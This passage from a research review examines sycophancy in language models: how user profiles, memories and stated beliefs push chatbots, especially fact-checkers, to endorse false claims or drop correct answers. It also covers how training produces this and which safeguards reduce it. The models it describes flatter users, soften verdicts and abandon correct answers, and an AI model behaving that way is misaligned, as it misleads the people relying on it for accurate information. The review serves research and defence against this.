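The user's wrong belief alone lowered accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. With a persona as well, the drops were 15 and 16 points. In philosophy, eight of the nine models agreed with wrong users about equally often with and without the persona. In law, Kelley and Riedl report no significant difference for seven models, and the only exception they name, Mistral Small 3.2, agreed less often with a persona (57.2% compared with 67.8%).

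The count of models is weaker evidence than it seems because, with about 500 questions per subject, a 5-point rise in agreement would often not be statistically significant in a single model. The averages are more informative because average accuracy would probably have dropped by more than one extra point if personas had raised agreement by 5 points in most models.

The same models did change their tone on questions that needed a written answer rather than a single letter. A judge model compared personalized and generic answers to the same question, so 50% would mean no difference. For requests for advice and moral judgments, it rated the personalized answer as more emotionally validating in about 65% of pairs and more tentative in about 69%. But the personalized moral judgments were no more lenient toward the user. On the advice questions, the judge picked the personalized answer as the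 one that accepted the user's view of the problem in only 27% of pairs.

Kelley and Riedl see this as a sign of independence, because the models used the persona to question how the user had framed the problem. That may be too generous, because the personas were random. A model that traces someone's buyer's remorse to a personality trait in the profile could be challenging the user for no good reason.

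*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that models were much more sycophantic on factual questions when they had memories of the user. The researchers started from long conversations involving 20 people and wrote 100 questions containing factual errors connected with these people's lives and interests. They scored answers from 0 (fully sycophantic) to 100 (fully resistant). The four models in the main comparison scored 81 to 92 without memories of the user and 38 to 62 with any of four memory systems.

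Hu and colleagues also looked inside the models to see why the scores fell. When a model writes an answer, it gives each part of its prompt a weight, called attention. Memories of the user received more than twice as much attention as the question, even after the researchers adjusted for length. The memory systems also retrieved memories that had nothing to do with the question. The high attention to memories is consistent with the fall in scores, but it doesn't prove that the memories changed the answers.

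Wang and colleagues found a smaller effect on factual answers. They reworded questions from standard tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge to sound like a user's own. Adding a user profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3%, although the right answers did not depend on the user.

| Study | Information about the user | Pressure from the user | Form of the answer | Result on factual questions |
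|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Profile that fits the question | A claim, with pressure to agree | Free text | Inappropriate agreement up 5.15 points |
| Hu and colleagues | Memories that fit the question | A factual error in the question | Free text | Resistance down from 81–92 to 38–62 |
| Wang and colleagues | Profile with no bearing on the answer | None built into the original test questions | Right or wrong | Accuracy down by up to 4.3% |
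| Kelley and Riedl | Random persona | "I strongly believe" a wrong answer | A single letter | No consistent change |

The choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement, since all four studies included Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best explanation is probably how relevant the profiles were. Kelley and Riedl's personas contained no opinions and had no connection with the exam questions, so a model couldn't tell from them which answer the user would like. The same was true of the Meta study's profile of a very different person, which also had almost no effect. If this explanation is right, a profile distorts a verdict when it contains a reason for the user to want a particular answer, as the rancher's does, and the studies may contradict each other very little.

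The pressure in the prompt may also have affected the results. Kelley and Riedl's users named the answer they wanted, so a persona gave the model no further information about it. Fu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because identity and opinion together moved models less than the sum of their separate effects. But users in the Meta study also stated their claims openly, and a matching profile still increased agreement with them. A stated belief can therefore reduce a profile's effect without eliminating it.

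The effects of question type and scoring are hard to separate here. An exam question has one right answer out of ten, and a model that replies with a single letter can't hedge, leave out the main fact or present a settled matter as open, so it couldn't give a softened answer like the one to the rancher. Graders who read free text can detect such answers, but they can also mistake a friendlier tone for agreement. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give the same models the same factual claims with matching and random profiles, with and without a stated belief, and ask for both a verdict label and an explanation.

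### How far the results apply to fact-checks

Most of these tests concern advice or politics, where the evidence constrains a model's answer less than it does on turbine payback. Whether someone behaved badly in a quarrel is a judgment, and the model is given only one side of the story. The 45-point rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reason for concern about memory profiles in general, but it would be a poor estimate of how often a profile changes a fact-check. The 5.15-point figure for factual claims in the Meta study is a better starting point, although it comes from messages written to invite agreement.

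The political results come from a task even less like giving a verdict. Fu and colleagues asked for commentary on items that supported both sides, so a model could change its emphasis without getting anything wrong. The results probably apply best to claims that are misleading or hard to verify. Professional fact-checkers often disagree about posts on X, and where the evidence allows several reasonable verdicts, a user's politics could influence which one the model gives. The way the commentary changed is also relevant to clear-cut claims, because the softened answer misled the rancher in the same way, by leaving out one side's facts.

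Tone matters because a model can be sycophantic without calling a false claim true. Kelley and Riedl gave models debate topics and told them that the user strongly agreed or disagreed. In 70.4% of pairs, the personalized reply was more open and less confident than the other. In one model, adding a sentence or two of demographic details had an effect, while adding a passage about Washington, D.C. did not. Some humility may be welcome on contested topics like these, but a fact-checker that became less sure about turbines after learning the user's age and income would show verdict drift even if it never agreed with him.

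Pressure can also build up over a conversation. Kelley and Riedl had one model defend a position for ten rounds against another that kept disagreeing. Giving the defender its opponent's persona didn't make it change sides significantly more often, but it did change sides more often when the opponent argued from personal experience, with stories about family, work and personal stakes. A rancher who keeps arguing about his land and livelihood may therefore be more likely to change a chatbot's answer than his stored profile would be, though the study tested only contested positions in a single model.

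Many fact-checking chatbots look things up before they answer, but this may not keep their answers steady when they know something about the user. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) tested models that had to find evidence in financial documents using search tools. When the prompt included personal context that contradicted the correct answer, the models performed significantly worse even though they could search for the evidence. Filtering the input with another model could restore their performance. The models may have treated the personal context as evidence about the question, and not just as a sign of what the user wanted to hear.

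Companies have also released newer models since these studies. The Meta study goes up to Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Wang and colleagues include GPT-5.4. Progress so far looks uneven. GPT 5.1 was the only model in Jain and colleagues' study that neither conversations nor memory profiles made significantly more sycophantic. Yet GPT-5.4's resistance score in Wang and colleagues' test fell from 76.2 to 10.3 out of 100 when the model received a profile. The tests differ too much to show that the later model is worse, but they show that a good result on one kind of question doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

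## Training studies on what teaches a model to agree or to correct

In the Meta study, matching profiles affected some models far more than others, probably in part because of differences in training. A base model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers to turn it into a chatbot. Then, in preference training, people or other AI models compare the chatbot's answers, and it learns to write more of the kind they prefer.

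### How preference training can reward agreement

Preference training usually starts with pairs of answers to the same question. Raters pick the better answer in each pair, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices by scoring every answer. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

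where r is an answer's score. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with the rancher over one that corrects him 55% of the time, perhaps because it is more pleasant to read. The agreeing answer then scores about 0.2 points higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what training does with such a gap. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) In the ideal case, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to

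(probability before training) × e^(β × r)

where β is how hard the developer trains for reward. If the model agreed with the rancher 20% of the time before, it will agree 23% of the time with β = 1, 41% with β = 5 and 65% with β = 10. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model.

The effect is much smaller when the model gives the same answer almost every time before training. If it had agreed with the rancher only 1% of the time, β = 5 would raise that to 2.7%. Preference training should therefore distort verdicts on uncertain claims more than on well-settled ones like turbine payback. But agreement can increase even when corrections score higher on average, because hard training favours the highest-scoring answers, and a few very well-written ones like the softened answer could be enough to cause the increase.

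### What human raters preferred

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether raters prefer agreement in three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, paid crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to an open website voted on answers that usually came from two different models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries compared four answers at a time. When the user had made a claim, the researchers used their grader to score how agreeable the answers were.

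| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The gaps were often largest where agreement was warranted. For valid factual claims, they were 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For contested factual claims, they were 9.8, 7.8 and 1.1. One exception was invalid claims about morals or relationships, where Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The results seem to depend a lot on who does the rating and what they think they are judging.

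These results make it less likely that raters simply like flattery. But a model could still learn from the many valid claims in the data that agreement is rewarded, and then agree with false claims too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment by Azarbal and colleagues in which this happened. In the training examples, users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. The model learned to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the three datasets, so we don't know how much sycophancy the gaps would produce.

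### AI judges with well-meant instructions

Developers can also have an AI model rate the answers according to a rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a rubric that rewards a desirable quality could accidentally teach sycophancy. From a list of 3,602 values, they selected 20, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy.

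Some of the rubrics defined their value as not contradicting people. The supportiveness rubric favoured answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had an opposite rubric, which for supportiveness rewarded honest criticism and appropriate doubt.

The researchers used each rubric to train a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, the judge scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the average for that prompt more likely. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% with the rubrics that emphasised the values and 36.93% with their opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.89%. The gap was in the same direction for all 20 values and was widest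 for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew from 0.34 points after ten steps to 1.66 after 500, and was still growing when training ended.

The effect is modest, and it comes from a single small model with values chosen to produce it. When the researchers tried 20 values picked at random, some of the gaps went the other way. The problem therefore seems to lie less in the values themselves than in rubrics that treat correction as unkind. A rubric could presumably define a supportive answer as one that tells users when they are wrong. The opposite rubrics may also have led the model to dispute more true claims, which the inappropriate agreement rate doesn't count.

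### Agreement learned before preference training

Preference training may contribute less to sycophancy than people often assume. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. They measured how often the models gave up correct answers under pushback, echoed users' opinions, and validated users who asked for personal advice. After fine-tuning alone, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

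The most relevant test for fact-checking used maths and medical questions. After the models answered, a simulated user disputed their answers with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The base models gave up correct answers at rates of 59 to 78%, and the fine-tuned models at 51 to 61%. Preference training then lowered the rate in two model families and raised it by 3.3 points in the third. Overall, the later training made most of these models somewhat better at standing by a correct answer, but they still gave way very often.

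The small models may still have picked up human raters' preferences indirectly, because much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had gone through preference training.

Yang and colleagues also looked at which training data might make models sycophantic. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets were fine-tuning datasets, and datasets written around personas tended to score higher than others. Training a chatbot on personalized conversations might therefore encourage sycophancy, although a high score doesn't prove that a dataset caused it.

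Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain some of the disagreement about where sycophancy comes from. They ran 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and separated how hard a user's claim pushes a model from how firmly the model holds its answer:

firmness = log(probability of its own answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)

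A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its firmness. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the user's suggestion 5%. Its firmness is 2.9, so a push of 2 won't change the answer. If the probabilities are 60% and 30%, its firmness is 0.7, so the same push will change the answer.

Every base model already gave some weight to claims in the question, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. Later training made models much firmer in their answers, so they switched less often, but it didn't generally reduce the weight they gave the user's claim. This firmness makes it just as hard for a user to correct a wrong answer as to talk the model out of a right one.

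Later training also made every model more likely than its base version to give up a correct answer when the user replied only, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models largely kept their correct answers. Those in the other study may have given way more often because the simulated user offered arguments and citations. Models that had gone through later training followed "I think the answer is X" on 12 to 52% of questions when it came before the question, and on 61 to 100% when it came after their answer.

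If the same is true of fact-checking chatbots, the rancher could do more to change a verdict by disputing it than by stating his beliefs at the start. The main experiments used fairly small models that answered with a single letter without reasoning first, so current chatbots may well be harder to sway.

### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a developer who wants friendly corrections can train a model to be warm without making it less accurate. They collected 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style. GPT-4o had to express empathy, offer reassurance and validate feelings while leaving all facts unchanged. The full instructions are in an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic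 makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers and compared each with its original.

The warm models made more mistakes. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, from original error rates that ranged from 4 to 35% depending on the task. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages.)

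When users added a false belief to the question, warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users also expressed an emotion, the difference was 12.1 points. In a separate analysis of personal remarks added to the questions, sadness had the largest effect, widening the gap from 7.43 points to 11.9. If a rancher writes that he is miserable about the wind farm and thinks turbines never repay their energy, he is expressing both sadness and a false belief, so a warm model would probably be more likely than the original to agree with him.

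Fine-tuning of any kind might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except for Llama-8b on the knowledge test, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but that explained little of the difference in error rates.

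This is some of the best evidence that training a model to change its style can also change which claims it endorses. The training examples were meant to alter only style, but the models became more willing to say false things. Training for persuasion similarly made models less accurate. However, the examples used to change style came from a general mix of conversations, and weren't chosen to show a model kindly telling people they were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but it is not yet known whether that would preserve accuracy.

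### When users' approval becomes a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

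Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when users react positively.

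This is a company's own explanation, and it doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes. It is plausible, though, because people in experiments also like sycophantic answers. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, people who got the endorsement felt 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship.

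Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Across this and two related experiments, they rated sycophantic answers about 9 to 15% higher in quality. Many described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair". If a fact-checking team asked users whether its chatbot was unbiased, people the chatbot had misled might therefore say yes.

In one of these experiments, with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues varied the chatbot's tone separately from the content. A warm, human-like style did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that a friendly tone does little harm to readers when the content is the same, and that the main danger of warmth is how training for it affects the model. But evidence can't settle who is right in a personal conflict. The experiment also compared the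 flattering chatbot with a disapproving one and had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics, which are closer to a fact-checker's work. Participants stated their views on gun control, and how certain they were, before random assignment (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. People enjoyed these chatbots because of the validation, and the researchers concluded that users may not notice the sycophancy (PsyPost, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*).

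### Training against sycophancy and its costs

One remedy is to change what the model is rewarded for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose sorting preference data by whether the user's claim is valid, then reweighting it so that the model isn't rewarded for agreeing when the user needs correcting, but they haven't trained a model this way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop preference training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before. Both methods require the developer to know which users in the training data are wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would also discourage the model from confirming true claims.

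Consistency training avoids some of this work. The developer asks a question without any hint about the user's opinion and keeps the model's answer. The developer then adds an irrelevant cue, such as the user's own guess, and trains the model to respond as it did before. To measure the result, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses

bias = P(suggested answer, with the cue) − P(suggested answer, without the cue)

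If a model calls the turbine claim true 5% of the time normally and 30% of the time when the rancher says he believes it, the bias is 25 percentage points. This bias is the same as verdict drift, and the same training could use a profile as the cue instead of a stated belief. The study compared four methods on five models. Before training, the models sided with the user on an average of 90% of opinion questions, where 50% would be neutral.

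The developer can match either the model's words or its internal activity. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the two. Matching the words protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Matching the internal activity had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. Neither method needs separately written answers, so the developer can generate fresh training data whenever the model changes.

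Consistency training treats the model's usual answer as the right one, even when it is wrong. If a chatbot gives everyone the softened answer about turbines, training it to ignore the rancher's opinion will only make it give him that answer more reliably. A developer would need to check that the model's verdicts without a cue are accurate before training it to repeat them.

Reducing sycophancy can also make a model stubborn. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models factual questions together with someone's suggested answer. In half of the cases, the model was wrong at first and the suggestion was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also accepted only 27% of suggestions from sources the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, while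 Sonnet 5 accepted 98%.

Measures against sycophancy had the same side effect within individual models. The researchers added instructions or adjusted a model's internal activity as it answered. The more a measure reduced deference to users, the more it tended to reduce acceptance of trustworthy sources (correlations of 0.87 and 0.90). In open models, they also removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy. The models kept most of their other abilities but became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. None of these measures involved training, but training against sycophancy could easily have the same side effect if it acts on the same parts of the model.

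Models may follow a user's wrong suggestions partly because they treat the user's claim as weak evidence. They followed wrong suggestions about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer as they did otherwise, so pleasing the user can't be the whole explanation. This would also help explain why a profile can sway a model that has search tools, since the model may count the profile's contents as evidence about the claim.

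Training a fact-checker to be less sycophantic could make it stubborn enough to cancel out the benefit. Suppose users ask about 100 claims, half of them true, which is roughly the share in Grok's verdicts on X. A sycophantic chatbot endorses ten of the false claims and disputes two of the true ones, making 12 mistakes. Training halves its inappropriate agreement rate, so it endorses only five false claims, but it now disputes ten true ones. Its users are worse off because it makes 15 mistakes in total.

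There is some reason to think developers can avoid this. Yao and colleagues list three things a well-trained model should do: keep a firmly held answer when the user merely objects, give a credible source more weight than a discredited one, and change its mind more readily when it was unsure. None of their models did all three, but each ability appeared in at least one. Training data for a fact-checker could encourage the combination by including both users who are right and users who are wrong, and both objections with good evidence and objections with none.

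## Safeguards that keep the verdict independent of the user

A fact-checking team that can't retrain its model can still control what the model reads, and when. The basic idea is to let only the claim and the evidence determine the verdict, and to bring in the profile afterwards:

verdict = V(claim, evidence)

correction = D(verdict, evidence, profile)

V and D are separate steps, though the same model could carry out both. If a chatbot does both at once with access to the user's profile, the profile could affect the verdict.

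### Deciding before the profile arrives

Suppose the rancher writes, "I run cattle next to where they want to put these things, and there's no way a turbine ever makes back the energy in all that steel." A two-step fact-checker could handle this as follows:

1. A model turns the message into neutral questions. Does a wind turbine generate as much energy over its life as it took to build? How much of that energy goes into the steel? The cattle, the planned wind farm and "there's no way" stay behind.
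2. A fresh copy of the model, which sees only these questions, searches for evidence and writes a short record. The verdict is "false", with high confidence. The key evidence is that a turbine on a reasonable site usually repays its energy within about a year and runs for 20 to 25. The caveat is that a turbine on a site with very little wind may never do so.
3. Another copy reads the record, the original message and the profile, and writes the correction. It can mention calves and pasture, and agree that steel takes a lot of energy, but it can't edit the record.
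4. A final check compares the correction with the record before the rancher sees it.

The question about steel is included because the rancher's reasons deserve an answer. Removing them along with his identity would discard the kind of tailoring that is better supported by evidence. The search also has to run without his identity, so that his politics can't affect which outlets it covers.

In some of the correction experiments, such as *MisinfoEval* and the election study, the researchers supplied the correct label, so the verdict did not depend on the user. Readers' beliefs became more accurate in both, which suggests that an AI can deliver corrections effectively when the verdict is right.

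The first step can leak information about the user. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026), GPT-4.1 wrote prompts for a copy of itself that was not supposed to know a person's race or gender. The prompts never stated either, but 18 to 33% of them, depending on the instructions, revealed gender through a pronoun. In the rancher's case, leaving in "near grazing land" might be enough to hint at who is asking.

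### Checking the tailored text

The delivery step can still omit the verdict. The tailored corrections about Pfizer's chief executive started from a fixed summary but left out the word "misquote". A sentence-by-sentence check of the text would have missed this omission, so the check has to go through the record and confirm that each item appears in the text.

In the rancher's case, the system would check for "false" or a clear equivalent, the payback time on an ordinary site, the working life, and the caveat about poor sites. The softened answer includes the caveat but omits the verdict and the payback time, so the system would reject it and either try again or send the generic correction.

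Confidence is harder to compare, because a few hedges can weaken a verdict without removing it. The fact-checker could show the tailored text to a fresh copy of the model, without the record, and ask which verdict a reader would take from it and how firmly. If the answer is "it depends", the text has moved away from the original verdict.

In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system with a related check for chatbots that store memories of their users. In their example, the user is a cardiologist. The user's profession is a good reason to explain a new guideline in technical terms, but not to choose the user's preferred treatment when the patient's results favour another.

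In MemAdapter, the model first works out what a memory could and couldn't justify in different tasks where it might come up. It then turns this into instructions for the current question. Finally, it writes the answer and a hidden list that links each main passage to its source and to the relevant instruction, and checks the list before replying.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a simple memory system, accuracy on questions of objective fact was 59.3% without any safeguard. It rose to 75.7% with the first two stages and 79.0% with all three. Three rounds of ordinary reflection reached only 63.3%, so extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain.

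More than a fifth of the factual answers were still wrong. The last stage also changed how the model wrote the answer, so the extra 3.3 points can't all be attributed to the check. Because the check starts from the text, it is better at catching unsupported sentences than missing ones.

The newer GPT-5.6 Sol needed less help. With the same memory system, MemAdapter raised its accuracy on objective facts from 74.0% to 80.3%, but lowered its accuracy on questions that required information about the user from 75.7% to 70.7%. That would be a reasonable trade-off for a fact-checker, though perhaps not for a general assistant.

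### Keeping the profile out of factual questions

A simpler safeguard is to leave out the user's profile when they ask about a fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that memory systems hold profiles back, summarise them differently or exclude them when a user may need correcting. They didn't build such a system, but their baseline suggests that excluding profiles entirely would remove the extra agreement that profiles cause. The models would still agree inappropriately in more than a fifth of their answers.

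Loading only the memories relevant to the question doesn't keep the verdict independent, because those are the memories that distort it. In the Meta tests, only a matching profile made much difference. When Ning and colleagues used only accurate, highly relevant memories, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that had been right without the memory, 19.4% became wrong, all in the direction of the memory.

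Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sorted memories under headings such as health, finance and family to help models ignore irrelevant ones. The best version reduced how often memories from one part of life affected unrelated answers by an average of 8.8 percentage points. But sycophancy barely changed. The seven models failed 96.5% of the sycophancy tests with an unsorted list and about 95% with a sorted one.

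A stricter filter, which loaded only memories similar enough to the question, reduced spillover from 56.2% to 24.4% of tests. But the models then failed to use helpful memories well 71.3% of the time, up from 23.3%.

Asking the model whether it needs the profile works somewhat better. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini do this before answering, its score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20.3 to 48.0 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached only 34.0 with the same method, compared with 99.8 when it had no personal information. The method almost eliminated pointless mentions of the user's details, so answers could look much less personalized while still favoring the user's view.

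Ning and colleagues compared MemAdapter with four other safeguards on the benchmark that Hannoon and colleagues used. The table shows their results averaged over five memory systems, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Safeguard | Failed sycophancy tests | Failed to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 2.6% |
| Anti-Sycophancy | 72.0% | 3.4% |
| Self-ReCheck, which filters out unnecessary memories | 77.1% | 5.2% |
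| Dynamic Partition, which sorts memories by area of life | 76.7% | 2.4% |
| MemGate, which admits memories according to the question | 78.4% | 3.2% |
| MemAdapter | 54.1% | 3.6% |

The three methods that filter or sort memories hardly helped. (Self-ReCheck comes from Hu and colleagues.) MemAdapter did much better but still failed more than half of the tests. The benchmark deliberately pairs questions with memories likely to mislead a model, so everyday failure rates should be far lower. Still, letting the model see the user's beliefs while it decides is a weaker protection than removing them.

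What a system stores about a user can also make it repeat the user's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. They later asked the model a question on which that misconception would mislead it. GPT-5.2 switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one on 1.1% of science and medical questions when it saw the full conversation, and on 2.6% to 3.7% when it saw snippets from three commercial memory systems instead. On moral questions with a broadly agreed answer, the rate rose from 5.7% with the full conversation to between 18.1% and 41.2% with the snippets.

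Bensal and colleagues mainly blame how these systems compress a conversation, which can keep the user's misconception but drop the chatbot's correction. Storing the chatbot's side too, or summarising the conversation as a whole, reduced sycophancy in their tests. For the rancher, the memory would then be "asked whether turbines repay their energy and learned that they usually do within a year" instead of "believes turbines never repay their energy".

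Moving the user's profile further from the question is a weak safeguard. Even a very long technical conversation between the two reduced the profile's effect without eliminating it, and adding that much text before every question would be impractical for a fact-checker.

### Pretending not to know

A simpler approach might be to tell the model to answer as if it hadn't seen the profile. Christian and Mazor tested this self-blinding on 60 disputes, such as two flatmates arguing about when to wash up. The model always read both people's accounts in full and had to side with one of them. Only the order of the accounts and their labels changed, with each account sometimes labelled "my side" and sometimes "their side".

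Researchers measured, in log-odds, how much more a model favoured a position when it was labelled as the user's. Zero means the label made no difference, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The difference was 9.3 for GPT-4.1 and 16.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

Instructions didn't fix this. The researchers tried telling the models not to be sycophantic, to ignore which side was the user's, or to answer as they would have without knowing. Qwen's difference stayed above 11 with all three instructions. GPT-4.1's difference fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 with the last two, but telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the *other* person by 5.9.

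A companion test on race and gender suggests that pretending fails because models can't work out what they would have said without the information. Christian and Mazor compared decisions about matters such as loans and promotions with those the model made when it didn't have the information. GPT-4.1's answers differed from these blind ones by 3.9 on average. The gap grew to 9.2 when the model was told to imagine not knowing. It was still 7.3 when the conversation also included a version of the case with race and gender removed and the model was told to consider only that version.

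A developer can check what a model would say without knowing which side is the user's by asking a fresh copy that hasn't been told. Christian and Mazor did this by replacing "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side", then passing the blind copy's answer back to the original model. GPT-4.1 and Qwen both usually adopted that answer, and sycophancy fell well below the level with instructions alone. Some sycophancy remained because the models rejected the blind copy's answer more often when it went against the user. GPT-4.1 followed 83% of the answers that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't, while Qwen followed 94% and 89%.

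Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy, because the model could see the unbiased answer. The developer of a fact-checker should therefore make the blind verdict binding. The developer should also build the blind call into the system, because the models rarely made one themselves in the disputes and often left out necessary information when they did.

These were personal disputes, tested on two models that are now old. Evidence should constrain a verdict on turbines more tightly, and newer models may be better at disregarding information. Even if they are, the argument for real blinding holds, because a model can't react to a profile it never received.

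Comparing the model's answer with one from a blind copy could also help detect when the model is mirroring the user. Jain and colleagues suggest that models may be able to detect their own mirroring, which developers could use to reduce it. This is only a proposal, and the failures above give some reason to doubt it. The comparison would be more reliable than asking a model to judge its own independence.

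### Roles and political personas

Another idea is to give the model a role that calls for independence. Personas made the model question users more on advice but concede more to them in debates. Kelley and Riedl argue that this is because the model acts as an adviser in the first case and as a peer in the second.

This study doesn't show that writing "you are an independent adviser" at the top of a prompt would protect a verdict. Its roles came from different tasks, with different questions and instructions, so the tasks could explain the contrast. A proper test would use the same factual questions under several roles, with and without a profile.

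A role may not stop the model from using the profile either. The model had the same role in each debate, but its replies were more likely to become more open when the persona seemed to want validation.

In a more direct test of political personas, Fu and colleagues assigned five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona, then told them the user's identity, opinion or both. The persona explained up to 24.9% of the variation in where a model's answers fell politically, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user could move the model from its starting point.

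Suppose a user's profile pulls a model 5 points to the right. A neutral model moves from 0 to +5, and one with a left-wing persona might move from −4 to +1. The second answer looks more balanced, but the user has moved it just as far. A persona apparently changes the model's starting position without reducing the user's influence. A team that used a left-leaning persona to offset a right-leaning user's influence would be adding a second bias, which would not offset the influence of a left-leaning user asking the same question.

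### Rewording the question

People often check a claim by asserting it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether this phrasing makes models more sycophantic. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, reworded each as matching statements, beliefs and convictions, and gave all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions produced almost no sycophancy, while the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. Answers became more sycophantic as the user sounded more certain.

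The obvious remedy is to turn assertions back into questions. The researchers compared two ways of doing this against a plain instruction not to be sycophantic. The scores come from their statistical model, and lower is better.

| Safeguard | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| The model must not be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model rewords the message as a question, then answers | 0.16 |
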